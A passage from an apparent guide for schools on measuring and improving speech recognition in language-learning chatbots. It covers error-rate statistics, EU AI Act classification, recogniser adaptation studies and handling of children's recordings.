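|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference** | It's | | seven | o'clock | okay |
| **Transcript** | It | is | 7 | o'clock | OK |
| **Strict count** | wrong | extra | wrong | | wrong |

A strict program counts four errors in four words, an error rate of 100%, but a program that first converts contractions, numbers and spellings to a common form counts none.

The effect is smaller on real recordings but still large enough to mislead. Mansoor and colleagues scored the same transcripts of quiet English in different ways. The recognisers' error rates ranged from 3.9% to 13.6% when punctuation and capitals were ignored, and from 8.8% to 22.8% when both were counted. Converting numbers to digits and removing fillers lowered every rate by 1.0 to 3.8 points. The order of the recognisers barely changed, so scoring rules matter most when a school compares its own result with a supplier's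 figure.

A school should set its rules for scoring transcripts before it starts and apply them to every group. For conversation, it makes sense to ignore capitals and punctuation and to treat "7" and "seven" as the same. The rules shouldn't correct grammar, though, because changing "He go" to "He goes" would hide whether the recogniser kept the learner's mistake.

### A worked example

Suppose a school tests app A with ten French speakers and ten Vietnamese speakers, all aged 11 or 12 and at A1. The testers score the first 100 words of each pupil's free speech, so the number of recognition errors is also the word error rate for that pupil as a percentage. A week later, the Vietnamese speakers try a second chatbot, app B. All the figures are invented.

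| Group | Errors per 100 words, one number per pupil | Average |
|---|---|---|
| French speakers, app A | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12, 17, 28 | 10.0% |
| Vietnamese speakers, app A | 4, 7, 8, 10, 12, 15, 17, 20, 27, 40 | 16.0% |
| Vietnamese speakers, app B (same order) | 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 11, 12, 13, 19, 28 | 11.2% |

With app A, the accent gap is 6 percentage points (16.0 − 10.0), and the ratio is 1.6. But the groups overlap a lot. The French speaker with 28 errors did worse than nine of the ten Vietnamese speakers.

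The averages here give every pupil equal weight, as Herron and colleagues recommend. Adding up all the words instead would give talkative pupils more weight. If the French speaker with 28 errors had talked three times as long as everyone else, with every pupil's error rate unchanged, the group's total would be 156 errors in 1,200 words, or 13%.

The 6-point gap might be down to which ten pupils happened to take part. A method called the bootstrap estimates how much the gap would vary with other pupils. Here it works by resampling:

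1. Draw ten names at random from the French speakers, putting each name back after drawing it, so that some pupils come up twice and others not at all.
2. Do the same with the Vietnamese speakers.
3. Work out each group's average and the gap between them.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, which takes a computer a second or two, and sort the gaps from smallest to largest.
5. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is the 95% interval.

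For these pupils, the interval runs from about −2 to 14 points, so the chatbot might be much worse for Vietnamese speakers, or it might work about equally well for the groups. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation*, a 2022 paper on the same family of methods, explains the 95%: if the school repeated the whole test with 100 different sets of pupils, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true gap.

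It is important to draw pupils rather than words, because a hundred words from one child mostly show how well the recogniser handles that child's speech. If the school treated the 2,000 words as separate pieces of evidence, the interval would run from about 3 to 9 points, and the gap would look certain. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, simulated test results in which errors from the same source tended to occur together. In the most extreme case, 95% intervals that ignored this contained the true difference only 41% of the time, while intervals from resampling whole blocks, such as speakers, contained it 96% of the time.

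### How many learners are enough

One pupil can change the result a lot in a group of ten. In the example, leaving out the Vietnamese speaker who had 40 errors shrinks the gap from 6 points to about 3. Herron and colleagues say it can make sense to leave out extreme speakers when studying a group's general behaviour. A school should be reluctant to do that, since this pupil probably needs the most help, but it can report the gap with and without the pupil.

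Herron and colleagues also give a formula for the number of speakers needed in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the gap the school wants to be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the pupils' error rates, a measure of how much pupils in the same group differ. The two *z* values set how sure the school wants to be. With the usual choices of 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, they are 1.96 and 0.84, which gives these numbers of learners per group:

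| Gap to detect | Standard deviation of 10 points | Standard deviation of 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 63 | 141 |
| 10 points | 16 | 35 |
| 20 points | 4 | 9 |

Herron and colleagues also use 35 as their example. They describe the test as one-sided, meaning it looks for a gap in one direction only, but 35 is the number needed for a two-sided test. A one-sided test would need about 28. The smallest numbers in the table are too low, because a school can't estimate the standard deviation well from four pupils.

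In the worked example, the standard deviation is about 9 points, so the school would need about 38 pupils per group to detect a 6-point gap reliably. With ten per group, it would detect a real gap of that size only about three times in ten. Recording each pupil for longer helps only a little, because it doesn't reduce the differences between pupils.

An inconclusive result is not evidence that a chatbot treats groups of learners equally. In a thesis, Nanhekhan tested three recognisers on 48 people, sorted into nine groups by strongest language, and found no significant differences between the groups. Nanhekhan took this as a sign that the recognisers were not very sensitive to non-native speech. But with only about five people in each group, the test could have missed a large difference.

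A test with ten pupils can still show which of two apps makes fewer errors. App B made fewer errors than app A for each of the ten Vietnamese speakers, by 1 to 12 points. The average improvement was 4.8 points, and resampling the ten differences gives an interval of about 3 to 7. This comparison is much more precise because it uses the same pupils for both apps. Half of the pupils should try app B first, in case they speak more clearly the second time.

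The interval also matters less if the school only wants to know whether the chatbot works for its current pupils, because it has tested those pupils. A pupil with 40 errors in 100 words has a problem whatever the group average.

### From word error rate to damaged turns

A teacher may find it easier to think about how many of a pupil's turns will contain an error. If each word has the same chance *w* of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a turn of *k* words contains at least one error is

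$$1 - (1 - w)^k$$

With an error rate of 15%, for example, each word has an 85% chance of being right, so a five-word turn has a 44% chance (0.85⁵) of being entirely right. The other 56% of these turns contain at least one error.

| Word error rate | 3-word turns damaged | 5-word turns damaged | 10-word turns damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 15% | 39% | 56% | 80% |
| 25% | 58% | 76% | 94% |

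An error rate of 15% sounds tolerable, but it could mean that most five-word turns contain a mistake.

Recognition errors usually cluster, so they damage fewer turns than they would if they fell at random. Suppose learners speak 100 turns of five words each and the recogniser gets 75 words wrong, an error rate of 15%. If it got every word wrong in 15 turns and made no other mistakes, 15% of turns would be damaged. If it made one mistake in each of 75 turns, 75% would be. The word error rate is the same in both cases, but a pupil would probably find the two chatbots very different. The first would lose 15 turns completely, while many of the second's 75 mistakes may be harmless, such as "a" for "the".

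Errors also cluster by pupil. In the worked example, about 18% of five-word turns would be damaged for the Vietnamese speaker with 4 errors in 100 words, and about 92% for the one with 40. The school already has the transcripts, so it should count each pupil's damaged turns directly and use the formula only to interpret figures published elsewhere.

### Comparing the chatbot with human listeners

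A high error rate doesn't show whose fault the errors are. To find out, the school can play the same recordings to two adults who speak English well but don't know the pupils. Each listener hears the chatbot's question and the pupil's answer once and writes down the answer. A teacher who hears these accents every day would understand too much to be a fair comparison. For each turn there are four possible results:

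| | Chatbot's transcript is right | Chatbot's transcript is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Listeners are right** | Nothing to fix | Only the machine misheard, so try another recogniser, microphone or setting |
| **Listeners are wrong** | The accent may be unfamiliar to the listeners, or the recogniser may have guessed a likely word | The turn is hard for anyone, so work on the pupil's speech or the noise in the room |

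If most of the chatbot's errors fall in the top right box, telling pupils to speak more clearly would be unfair and unhelpful. The *TESOL Quarterly* comparison of human experts with Siri and Google Assistant suggests that this pattern can be more common with some first languages than others.

Writing takes time, so listeners can instead repeat each answer aloud as they hear it, a technique called shadowing. *A Perception-Based L2 Speech Intelligibility Indicator* (2025) uses native speakers' shadowing to find the parts of a learner's speech that people can't follow. It cites an earlier finding that obvious mispronunciations explained only 16% of the words listeners couldn't understand in a spoken English test. So when listeners stumble, the cause may be rhythm, grammar or word choice, and drilling single sounds may not help.

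A second recogniser is a poor substitute for human listeners. *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) found that Whisper's errors did not follow people's errors when the speed of speech changed. Two recognisers can also make the same mistakes, so a person might easily understand a pupil's answer that both get wrong.

### Is there a pass mark?

No published research shows a word error rate above which practice stops being useful, so any pass mark is a judgement. That judgement is easier to make by counting breakdowns in a lesson. If a pupil takes 40 turns in ten minutes and recognition errors change the meaning of 5% of them, the conversation goes wrong twice. At 20% it goes wrong eight times. Two breakdowns would probably be fine for most pupils, but eight would probably be too many for a nervous beginner. The limit should apply to each pupil,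 because a class average of two could include a child with ten. The alternative also matters, since an imperfect chatbot may be better than no speaking practice.

Feedback on mistakes needs a more accurate recogniser. Suppose a pupil makes 10 mistakes in 100 words and the recogniser gets 10 other words wrong. If the chatbot corrects everything that looks odd in the transcript, up to half of its corrections could be for things the pupil never said. A recogniser can also correct the pupil's grammar without showing the mistake, so a school that wants corrections needs to measure how many real mistakes appear in the transcript.

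No pass mark on this kind of test seems defensible for grading. A pupil's score would depend partly on how well the recogniser handles that pupil's voice, and in the worked example the number of errors ranged from 2 to 40. One short recording also gives an imprecise estimate. Even if errors were independent, 10 errors in 100 words would be compatible with a true error rate of about 6% to 17%. Closing the gap between groups wouldn't solve this, because a model can be fair across groups and still unfair to individual speakers, as *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) points out. A teacher can listen to the recording and give the grade instead.

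### Grading and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties short of a ban on systems it calls high-risk, including some in education. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) distinguish between formative evaluation, which helps a pupil improve, and summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification. Only the summative kind makes a system that evaluates learning high-risk. The examples in the draft suggest the following for voice chatbots:

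| Use of the chatbot | Likely status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Practice conversations with feedback for the pupil | Not high-risk |
| Pronunciation tips that teachers don't use for grades | Not high-risk |
| Making exercises easier or harder as the pupil goes along | Not high-risk |
| End-of-unit reports that a teacher uses when deciding grades | High-risk |
| Marking speaking tests that count towards a final grade | High-risk |
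| Recommending a beginner, intermediate or advanced class for a new pupil | High-risk |
| Inferring from a pupil's voice whether the pupil is nervous or bored | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |

So a school could buy a chatbot for practice and then make it high-risk by letting its reports influence grades. This applies even if a teacher makes the final decision, because the draft counts a report that informs the teacher's grade. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk also takes on the provider's duties, which few schools could meet.

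The ban on inferring emotions has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page. Single-model chatbots have access to tone of voice, so a school should ask whether an app reports on pupils' mood or confidence, and turn the feature off if it does.

The high-risk rules for education will apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the technical standards were late, and only one had appeared by October. The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and providers to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions, but it sets no maximum word error rate. A provider could therefore meet the requirement with a figure from adult speakers in quiet rooms, so a school would still need to test the system on its own pupils.

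## Adapting the recogniser to learners' speech

Few schools build their own recogniser, but some apps let a teacher or developer change the recogniser's settings, and a supplier can change the rest. Setting the language or supplying a list of likely words takes little effort. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of recordings, can reduce errors much more, but someone has to collect and transcribe the recordings first.

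These adaptations work best in chatbots that pass the recogniser's transcript to a separate language model. In a single-model chatbot, a better transcript may improve only the text on the screen, not the replies.

### Setting the language

An accent can mislead a recogniser that detects the language automatically, as Whisper's trouble with Malaysian English shows. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification*, tested language detectors on three collections of English spoken by non-native speakers. The largest detector labelled 93% of the clips as English in one collection, 57% in another and 14% in the third, which has Indian accents. Most of the wrong labels were the speaker's first language or a related one. For example, the detector labelled some Spanish-accented English as Catalan.

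Bafna and Wiesner (2025), in *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, found that shuffling short stretches of a recording made little difference to the language detectors they studied. This suggests that detectors rely more on brief sound patterns, where an accent is obvious, than on whole words.

Setting the recogniser to English means it doesn't have to detect the language, which may matter for learners' speech. *LearnerVoice* reports that Whisper's small English-only model got 18.4% of Korean adults' words wrong, while the multilingual large-v3, about six times its size, got 19.2% wrong. Kim and colleagues, who collected the recordings, think the larger model lost its advantage because it misidentified Korean-accented English as other languages.

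An English-only setting causes trouble when learners mix languages, which they do even when nobody invites them to. In *When Language Learners Code-Switch* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025), 39 Korean university students practised English with an AI partner for six weeks. They used some Korean in 22% of conversations with a partner that claimed to understand only English, and in 51% with a partner that understood both languages. Most switches within a sentence were a word or two long, and many were names of foods or holidays. One student said that cold noodles come with vinegar and *gyeoja* (mustard), and the partner started talking about *gyoja* (dumplings).

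Leaving the language unset doesn't solve this. According to *CoSE-E* (2026), a test of recognisers on mixed-language speech, Whisper then picks one language and translates the rest into English. A pupil who says "I played with my bhai" might see "I played with my brother", and the conversation would carry on without anyone noticing that the pupil didn't know the English word.

Some recognisers accept a hint naming the languages to expect. Kim, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are you speaking my languages?*, a Google DeepMind study, tried three kinds of hint with a Gemini model on recordings of single English words. They counted the transcripts that contained letters or characters foreign to English:

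| Hint given to the model | Hint names the right language | Hint names a wrong language |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe in this language | 1.7% | 22.5% |
| The speaker knows this language | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| The speech may mix this language with others | 2.3% | 2.0% |

The strict instruction works slightly better than a softer hint when it is right but fails badly when it is wrong, so the hint suits a class whose pupils have several first languages. However, this test measured only whether the writing looked like English. Hints mainly prevent absurd transcripts. On longer queries that mixed Hindi and English, spoken by synthetic voices, naming both languages lowered the word error rate only from 25.9% to 24.4%.

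Park and colleagues also gave some of their students a button to press when they changed language. The software cut the recording at those points and sent the Korean parts to a Korean recogniser, so it did not have to detect the language itself. Young beginners may struggle with a second button, though, since about 35% of the pupils in Delhi needed help with a single one. Even the best recogniser that Park and colleagues tested on the students' mixed speech had an error rate above 20%.

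An English-only setting makes sense for a class that keeps to English. Beginners who fall back on their first language need a recogniser that accepts both languages, especially since Mansoor and colleagues found that some recognisers set to English miss nearly everything said in the other language.

### Supplying names and words

A teacher who sets the topic "favourite food" can predict many of the unusual words pupils will say. Some recognisers accept a list of such words along with the audio, which makes them more likely to write "idli" where they would otherwise write "Italy".

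There are two common ways to use such a list. Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, added a component to Whisper that treats every word on the list as an extra entry in the model's vocabulary. At each step, the model can write an ordinary piece of text or a whole listed word, whichever fits the sound and the sentence better. They compared this with putting the list in the written instructions to models that accept both text and audio. The table shows the error rates on rare words in YouTube recordings:

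| System | No list | Only the words spoken | Those words plus 250 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper with the added component | 48.1% | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni, list in the instructions | 51.6% | 5.1% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-ASR, list in the instructions | 56.8% | 24.5% | 48.3% |

Both methods can help a lot, but models that process the list as instructions lose much of the benefit when the list is long. The middle column is also unrealistic, because no teacher knows exactly which rare words a pupil will say. Adding ten irrelevant words makes the list closer to one a teacher would write for a single topic, and with that list Qwen3-Omni's rate was 9.6%.

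A list can also make the recogniser transcribe words that the pupil didn't say. When Huber and Waibel gave their modified Whisper 250 words that nobody had spoken, its overall error rate on recordings of company earnings calls rose from 13.5% to 16.0%, mainly because it inserted words from the list. If "jalebi" is on the list, the recogniser may write "jalebi" when a pupil says "jelly".

Listing expected words in the recogniser's instructions sometimes does very little. Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026), in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, used OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe to transcribe 19 sides of old interview cassettes from Alaska. They gave it the speakers' names, short biographies and about 34 local terms. The typical change in word error rate was an increase of 0.6 points, well within the range of chance. The model transcribed the listed phrases slightly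 better, but they made up too few of the words to affect the overall rate.

The speakers were adults recorded on worn tapes, so pupils might benefit more. The result is still a reason to ask an app's maker how the list works. Cochran and colleagues note that Google, Amazon, AssemblyAI and Deepgram offer dedicated vocabulary features, separate from free-text instructions. A school that tries one should count how many names and listed words are recognised correctly, because an improvement there might barely change the overall error rate.

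Giving a recogniser more text can make it less accurate on children's speech. Gao, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts*, tested Whisper on existing recordings of 71 Dutch pupils aged 6 to 13 reading stories aloud. Without added text, Whisper got 9.4% of the words wrong. When the researchers supplied the story with invented reading mistakes in it, the error rate rose to between 11.3% and 13.1%, and Whisper copied some of the invented mistakes into its transcripts. An unrelated text full of mistakes lowered the rate to 8.1%, apparently because it gave Whisper an example of the transcript style the researchers wanted.

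The best result, 5.1%, came from a further step in which a language model compared the transcripts with the story word by word. An app could do the same whenever a pupil reads a set text, but not in free conversation, where there is no text to compare with.

For conversation, a list of ten or twenty words per topic, with the most likely words first, seems a reasonable start, because Huber and Waibel found that the models that were given a list as instructions did better with words near the beginning. Pupils' names are personal data, so first names are enough.

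### Using a larger model

Larger models of the same kind usually make fewer errors, as Roll and Graham's figures for Whisper showed. In the test by the speaking app Stimuler, Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, with 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), got 7% to 12% of learners' words wrong without extra training. The older Qwen2.5-Omni, with 3 billion, got 11% to 17% wrong.

But newer models are not always more accurate. On the Swiss pupils' English, Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 30%, compared with 25% for an earlier large version and 26% for the medium model. Larger models also cost more to run and can be slower.

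Changing the supplier can matter more than adjusting the settings. When Cochran and colleagues compared two commercial systems on the Alaskan cassettes, the error rates typically differed by about 18 points, far more than any effect of the word list. A school that can choose between two apps should try the other one before working on hints.

### Fine-tuning with an adapter

A recogniser stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them, which takes a lot of computing and can damage abilities the model already had. Many developers now train adapters instead, which are small additions to a model whose original numbers stay fixed.

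The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. If *W* is one of the model's tables, LoRA leaves it alone and adds the product of two much smaller tables, *B* and *A*:

$$W_{\text{adapted}} = W + BA$$

Suppose *W* has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, or 4 million numbers. With a rank of 32, *B* has 2,000 rows and 32 columns, and *A* has 32 rows and 2,000 columns. Training changes only the 128,000 numbers in *A* and *B*, about 3% as many as in *W*.

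A company can keep one copy of the large model and attach a different adapter for each group of learners, such as pupils in India or pupils in Indonesia.

### Stimuler's regional adapters

Husain and colleagues at Stimuler used recordings from the app's users in India, Indonesia and Latin America. The company's recogniser was especially bad at names, but only about a quarter of ordinary recordings contained one. So the researchers searched existing transcripts for signs of names, such as two capitalised words in a row, a title like "Dr" or a capital letter in the middle of a sentence. Between 70% and 78% of the recordings selected this way contained a name.

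They took 10,000 utterances per region and had Gemini transcribe them, as it did for the test recordings. They had tried professional transcribers, but found Gemini did better with local foods, bands and other names the transcribers didn't know. Then they trained one adapter per region for Qwen2.5-Omni, using 9,000 of the utterances and keeping the other 1,000 to choose the best version. Training each adapter took about six hours on a single graphics processor.

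They tested the adapters on about 2,000 further utterances per region. "Names right" in the table is entity recall, the share of spoken names that appear correctly in the transcript:

| Measure and region | Stimuler's old recogniser | Whisper | Model with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate, India | 13.0% | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| Word error rate, Indonesia | 18.2% | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| Word error rate, Latin America | 21.1% | 16.4% | 10.0% |
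| Names right, India | 53.6% | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| Names right, Indonesia | 55.2% | 79.2% | 84.6% |
| Names right, Latin America | 54.3% | 76.9% | 81.9% |

The paper's main result is that error rates fell from 13–21% to 6–10% and entity recall rose from 53–55% to 80–85%, compared with the company's old recogniser, a much smaller model. The adapted models got only about 1 to 5 percentage points more of the names right than Whisper did. They made about 40% fewer word errors than Whisper, but some of that improvement is of little use in conversation. The scoring used literal transcripts, so each "um" that Whisper left out presumably counted as an error. The adapted models kept 76–86% of such fillers, while Whisper kept under 8%.

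To check whether choosing recordings with names was worth the effort, the researchers also trained adapters on 10,000 randomly chosen utterances per region. Using recordings with names raised entity recall by a further 2.8 to 4.2 points, a modest gain that required only a few database searches.

A bigger problem is that Gemini wrote the transcripts for both training and testing. The adapted models learned to transcribe as Gemini does, perhaps including its mistakes, and scored higher for matching it. Whisper didn't have this advantage. The hand-checked transcripts agreed well with Gemini's, so the improvement is probably real, but it may be smaller than it looks. The paper also doesn't say whether any learners appeared in both the training and test data. The researchers work for the company and can't release the recordings, so nobody else can repeat the test.

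### Which recordings help

*LearnerVoice*, which used transcripts written by people, supports Stimuler's result. Kim and colleagues collected 50 hours of online lessons with 58 Korean adults and used most of them to fine-tune Whisper's small English-only model. This lowered its error rate on held-back recordings from 18.4% to 10.3%. Fine-tuning it instead on a similar number of words from native speakers' phone conversations lowered the rate to 15.0%. So about two-fifths of the improvement may have come from training on unscripted speech, and the rest from training on learners' speech.

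The same recordings can help one recogniser much more than another. In *Beyond Aggregate WER*, the study of online Spanish lessons, adapters trained on 15.6 hours of lessons cut the error rate of a model called MOSS from 26.5% to 16.4%, but Whisper's only from 34.5% to 32.3%. In a separate check, Whisper's adapter helped when the lessons were cut into 30-second pieces, as in training, but not when they were transcribed whole. A developer could therefore fine-tune a recogniser successfully and lose the benefit in an app that divides the audio differently.

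In the Spanish study, more recordings didn't make up for a mismatch in the kind of speech. Adapters trained on about 55 hours of interviews with learners made more errors on lessons than the original MOSS did. A commercial system from Meta, with no extra training, got 15.6% of the words wrong, slightly fewer than the best adapter, so finding a better recogniser may be easier than training one.

Shekoufandeh, Boersma and van den Bosch (2025), in *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper*, show how much the age and background of the speakers matter. They fine-tuned Whisper separately on four groups of Dutch speakers, with about 25 hours of recordings from native children and 9 to 12 hours from each of the other groups. These are its error rates on children who were not native speakers:

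| Recordings used for fine-tuning | Error rate on non-native children |
|---|---|
| None | 38.5% |
| Native elderly people | 29.2% |
| Non-native adults | 27.6% |
| Native children | 26.7% |
| Non-native children | 13.1% |
| All four groups together | 10.9% |

Training on any other group helped, partly because all the recordings contain the same kind of short, spontaneous answers, but training on the children's own group helped far more. An app tuned on adult learners may therefore still struggle with an eleven-year-old like Camille. Training on everyone worked best, perhaps simply because it used nearly five times as much speech as the non-native children's recordings alone. The paper doesn't say whether any of the same children appear in both the training and test sets. If they do, the error rate for new children would be higher than 13.1%.

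### When the average improves and beginners do worse

*Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR* reports that training an ordinary adapter for Whisper-small on learners' recordings cut the overall error rate from 10.2% to 9.2%. But the rate rose by about a fifth for A2 learners, the lowest level in the data, which matters to anyone choosing an app for beginners. A2 learners had spoken only 2.7% of the words, so the adapter mostly learned from more advanced speakers. It also started adding words to beginners' transcripts. In one test set, 224 of the 295 added words were "and", probably where a learner had paused or said "um".

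The researchers tried two remedies. They trained the model to estimate each speaker's CEFR level while it learned to transcribe, so that it would learn how beginners' speech differs. They also made more varied examples from the few A2 recordings by blanking out short stretches of time and frequency bands. They avoided speeding up or slowing down the recordings because speed is one sign of a speaker's level. Together, the remedies reduced the overall error rate to 7.2%, and A2 learners gained the most compared with the ordinary adapter. The data had no A1 learners, so a school with complete beginners would still need to run its own test.

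Accents raise the same problem, since ordinary training reduces the average error, which depends most on the largest groups. In *Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025) tried to spread the gains across 26 accent groups. Despite the title, their method uses no typed prompts. It combines ordinary training with three additions: one concentrates on whichever group currently has the most errors, another discourages overconfident guesses, and the third favours patterns that hold in every group.

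| Model and training | Average error rate | Gap between best and worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large, no fine-tuning | 58.3% | 114.0 points |
| Whisper-large, ordinary fine-tuning | 26.7% | 30.1 points |
| Whisper-large, combined method | 24.1% | 30.8 points |
| SeamlessM4T-medium, no fine-tuning | 67.2% | 42.5 points |
| SeamlessM4T-medium, ordinary fine-tuning | 40.5% | 50.8 points |
| SeamlessM4T-medium, combined method | 29.0% | 29.0 points |

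The combined method helped both models on average, but it narrowed the gap only for SeamlessM4T, a model from Meta. For Whisper-large, ordinary fine-tuning had already produced nearly all the improvement. Concentrating on the worst group without the other additions left Whisper-large with a higher error rate than ordinary fine-tuning did, 33.3% against 26.7%. The methods also differed less in larger Whisper models. Error rates by group are therefore better evidence of fairness than a supplier's claim to have trained for it.

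### Many speakers or many accents

When a developer has only a few hours of recordings, the number of speakers seems to matter more than the range of accents. In *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) trained a recogniser on American speakers and tested it on learners with six first languages, none of them in the training data. They measured the character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words. With five hours of training speech, the rate was 17.3% when the recordings came from five people and 15.7% when they came from fifteen. Training on up to 40 hours from a single American improved results for other Americans, but the error rate for learners stayed at around 20%.

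Next they kept the number of speakers at 20 and replaced up to four of the Americans with Irish, British, Canadian and New Zealand speakers. This made little difference to the learners' error rate.

These results don't show that accents are unimportant, because the extra accents all belonged to native speakers and each came from only one person. As a best case for comparison, the researchers trained a separate model on learners with the same accents as the test speakers, but they did not test whether adding a few such learners to the American recordings would help. The Dutch results suggest that it would, and Yong and colleagues say that longer recordings help with accents already in the recogniser's training data. A developer who knows which learners will use the app should record many of them for a short time each. A developer who doesn't know should still look for many speakers, but worry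 less about collecting every accent.

### Literal or corrected transcripts

Developers must also decide whether the training transcripts should be literal, keeping the learner's mistakes, or corrected. A recogniser learns whichever style they use.

The Swiss project wanted a chatbot that could correct pupils, so it needed literal transcripts. Michot and colleagues had an agency transcribe the 85 hours of English they had recorded from 327 pupils in grades 4 to 6 and mark each mistake. The question "What do you favourite food?", which Whisper's large model corrected, shows how much the choice matters:

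| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Literal transcript** | What | do | you | favourite | food |
| **Whisper** | what's | | your | favorite | food |
| **Count** | wrong | missing | wrong | | |

The recogniser's output has three errors in five words when scored against the literal transcript, a word error rate of 60% (the scoring ignores the American spelling). The rate is 0% when the output is scored against a corrected transcript, "What's your favourite food?"

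Word error rate doesn't show how many of the pupil's mistakes survived, so the researchers devised a measure that looks only at the words marked as mistakes:

$$\text{error-preservation rate} = \frac{\text{marked words changed} + \text{marked words missing}}{\text{all marked words}}$$

The figure is the share of the learner's mistakes that the recogniser lost, so lower is better, despite the name. If the transcriber marked "do" and "you" as mistakes in the pupil's question, Whisper's rate is 2 ÷ 2, or 100%, because it dropped one and changed the other. The researchers' own fine-tuned model produced "what do you favorite food", which keeps both, so its rate is 0%.

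Across all pupils, Whisper's large model lost 47% of the marked words, and the fine-tuned model lost 38%. The difference was larger for some common mistakes. When pupils wrongly said "have", the fine-tuned model kept it 87.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Whisper. Fine-tuning helped much less with pronunciation. When pupils said "de" for "the", the fine-tuned model wrote "the" about 95% of the time, so a teacher couldn't use its transcripts to find that problem.

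The fine-tuned model had a higher word error rate than Whisper (30% against 25%), with about a fifth as many parameters. A tutor using it would see more of the pupils' mistakes but also more words that they never said. The error-preservation rate doesn't count these. If a pupil correctly says "has" and the recogniser writes "have", the rate stays the same, but the chatbot may correct a mistake that the pupil didn't make. Comparisons of recognisers for feedback should count the mistakes that a recogniser adds as well as those it removes.

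Stimuler trained its adapters to produce two transcripts at once. The literal one shows learners their own hesitations, and the corrected one goes to the program that writes the reply. The researchers measured how well the literal transcript kept names and fillers, but didn't publish a figure for grammar mistakes.

| Purpose | Suitable transcript | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Replying to the learner | Corrected | The correction may guess the wrong meaning |
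| Feedback on grammar | Literal, perhaps beside a corrected version | Mistakes that the recogniser added or removed |
| Feedback on hesitation | Literal, including fillers and restarts | Many recognisers drop these |
| Feedback on reading aloud | Literal, compared with the set text | Correct words that the program flags as mistakes |
| Marking | Literal, written or checked by a person with the recording | No automatic transcript is reliable enough by itself |

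Language models can usually understand "What do you favourite food?", so a literal transcript is often good enough for generating a reply too. A corrected transcript is more useful when the sentence is full of restarts.

Reading aloud is easier to check than conversation because the program has the text the pupil is meant to say. The best method Gao and colleagues tried found 70% of the Dutch children's reading mistakes, compared with 31% for Whisper without help. About a quarter of the mistakes the method flagged were false alarms, so it could help a teacher choose which passages to listen to but shouldn't be used by itself to mark a child down.

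### The cost of recording children

The computing for an adapter like Stimuler's, six hours on one rented processor, costs tens of dollars at most. People's time costs far more. The Swiss team first tried out its activities with a class and dropped those in which pupils mostly pointed or made too much noise. Collecting the recordings then took nine months, 20 teachers and eight schools, and the agency had to transcribe everything and mark the mistakes. If a careful transcriber needs eight hours for each hour of speech, 85 hours would take about four months of full-time work.

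Many project teams run out of money or patience when transcribing learners' speech. The Speak & Improve collection has about 315 hours of recordings, but only 73.8 hours have transcripts. Michot and colleagues describe an Italian collection with about 275 hours of pupils' English, of which 16 have transcripts.

Children's recordings also need protection, because anyone who knows a child can recognise the voice even if the transcript omits the child's name. The Swiss team obtained approval from government bodies, permission from each school's principal and written consent from every child's parent or guardian. In the consent form, the team explained how it would store the recordings and warned that project members might recognise a child's voice. It replaced names with codes before sharing anything, and discarded recordings if a family had withdrawn consent or the paperwork was incomplete.

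For the same reason, the researchers published the fine-tuned model but not the recordings. Other teams can use the recordings only in a joint project with a signed agreement. This protects the pupils but makes it harder for others to check the results or improve on the model.

Developers can sometimes use existing recordings of children instead of making their own. *Age-Aware Adapter Tuning for Children's Speech Recognition* (2026) describes adapters trained on recordings of children that the organisers of a public competition supplied without identifying details. But Michot and colleagues found far fewer collections of speech from child learners than from children speaking their first language, so existing recordings are more useful for adapting a recogniser to young voices than to beginners' English.

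A school may be supplying training data without realising it. Stimuler trained its adapters on recordings of its own users, and another app could do the same with pupils' conversations. The school should ask whether the supplier trains on pupils' recordings, whether the school can refuse, and what happens if a parent later changes their mind. Deleting a recording doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

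## Handling recognition errors during a lesson

Even a well-adapted recogniser will get some turns wrong. Sometimes the chatbot causes the error by replying while the pupil is still thinking, which a change of settings can prevent. When the recogniser mishears a word, a quick check can stop the mistake from disrupting the conversation that follows. If the check fails, the pupil needs a teacher's help, or at least a way to move on.

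### Who decides when a turn is over

A chatbot can let the learner mark the end of a turn, or it can try to detect it.

| Method | How it works | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold to talk | The learner holds a button down while speaking | Letting go early cuts off the last word |
| Tap to talk | The learner taps once to start and once to finish | A forgotten second tap leaves the microphone open |
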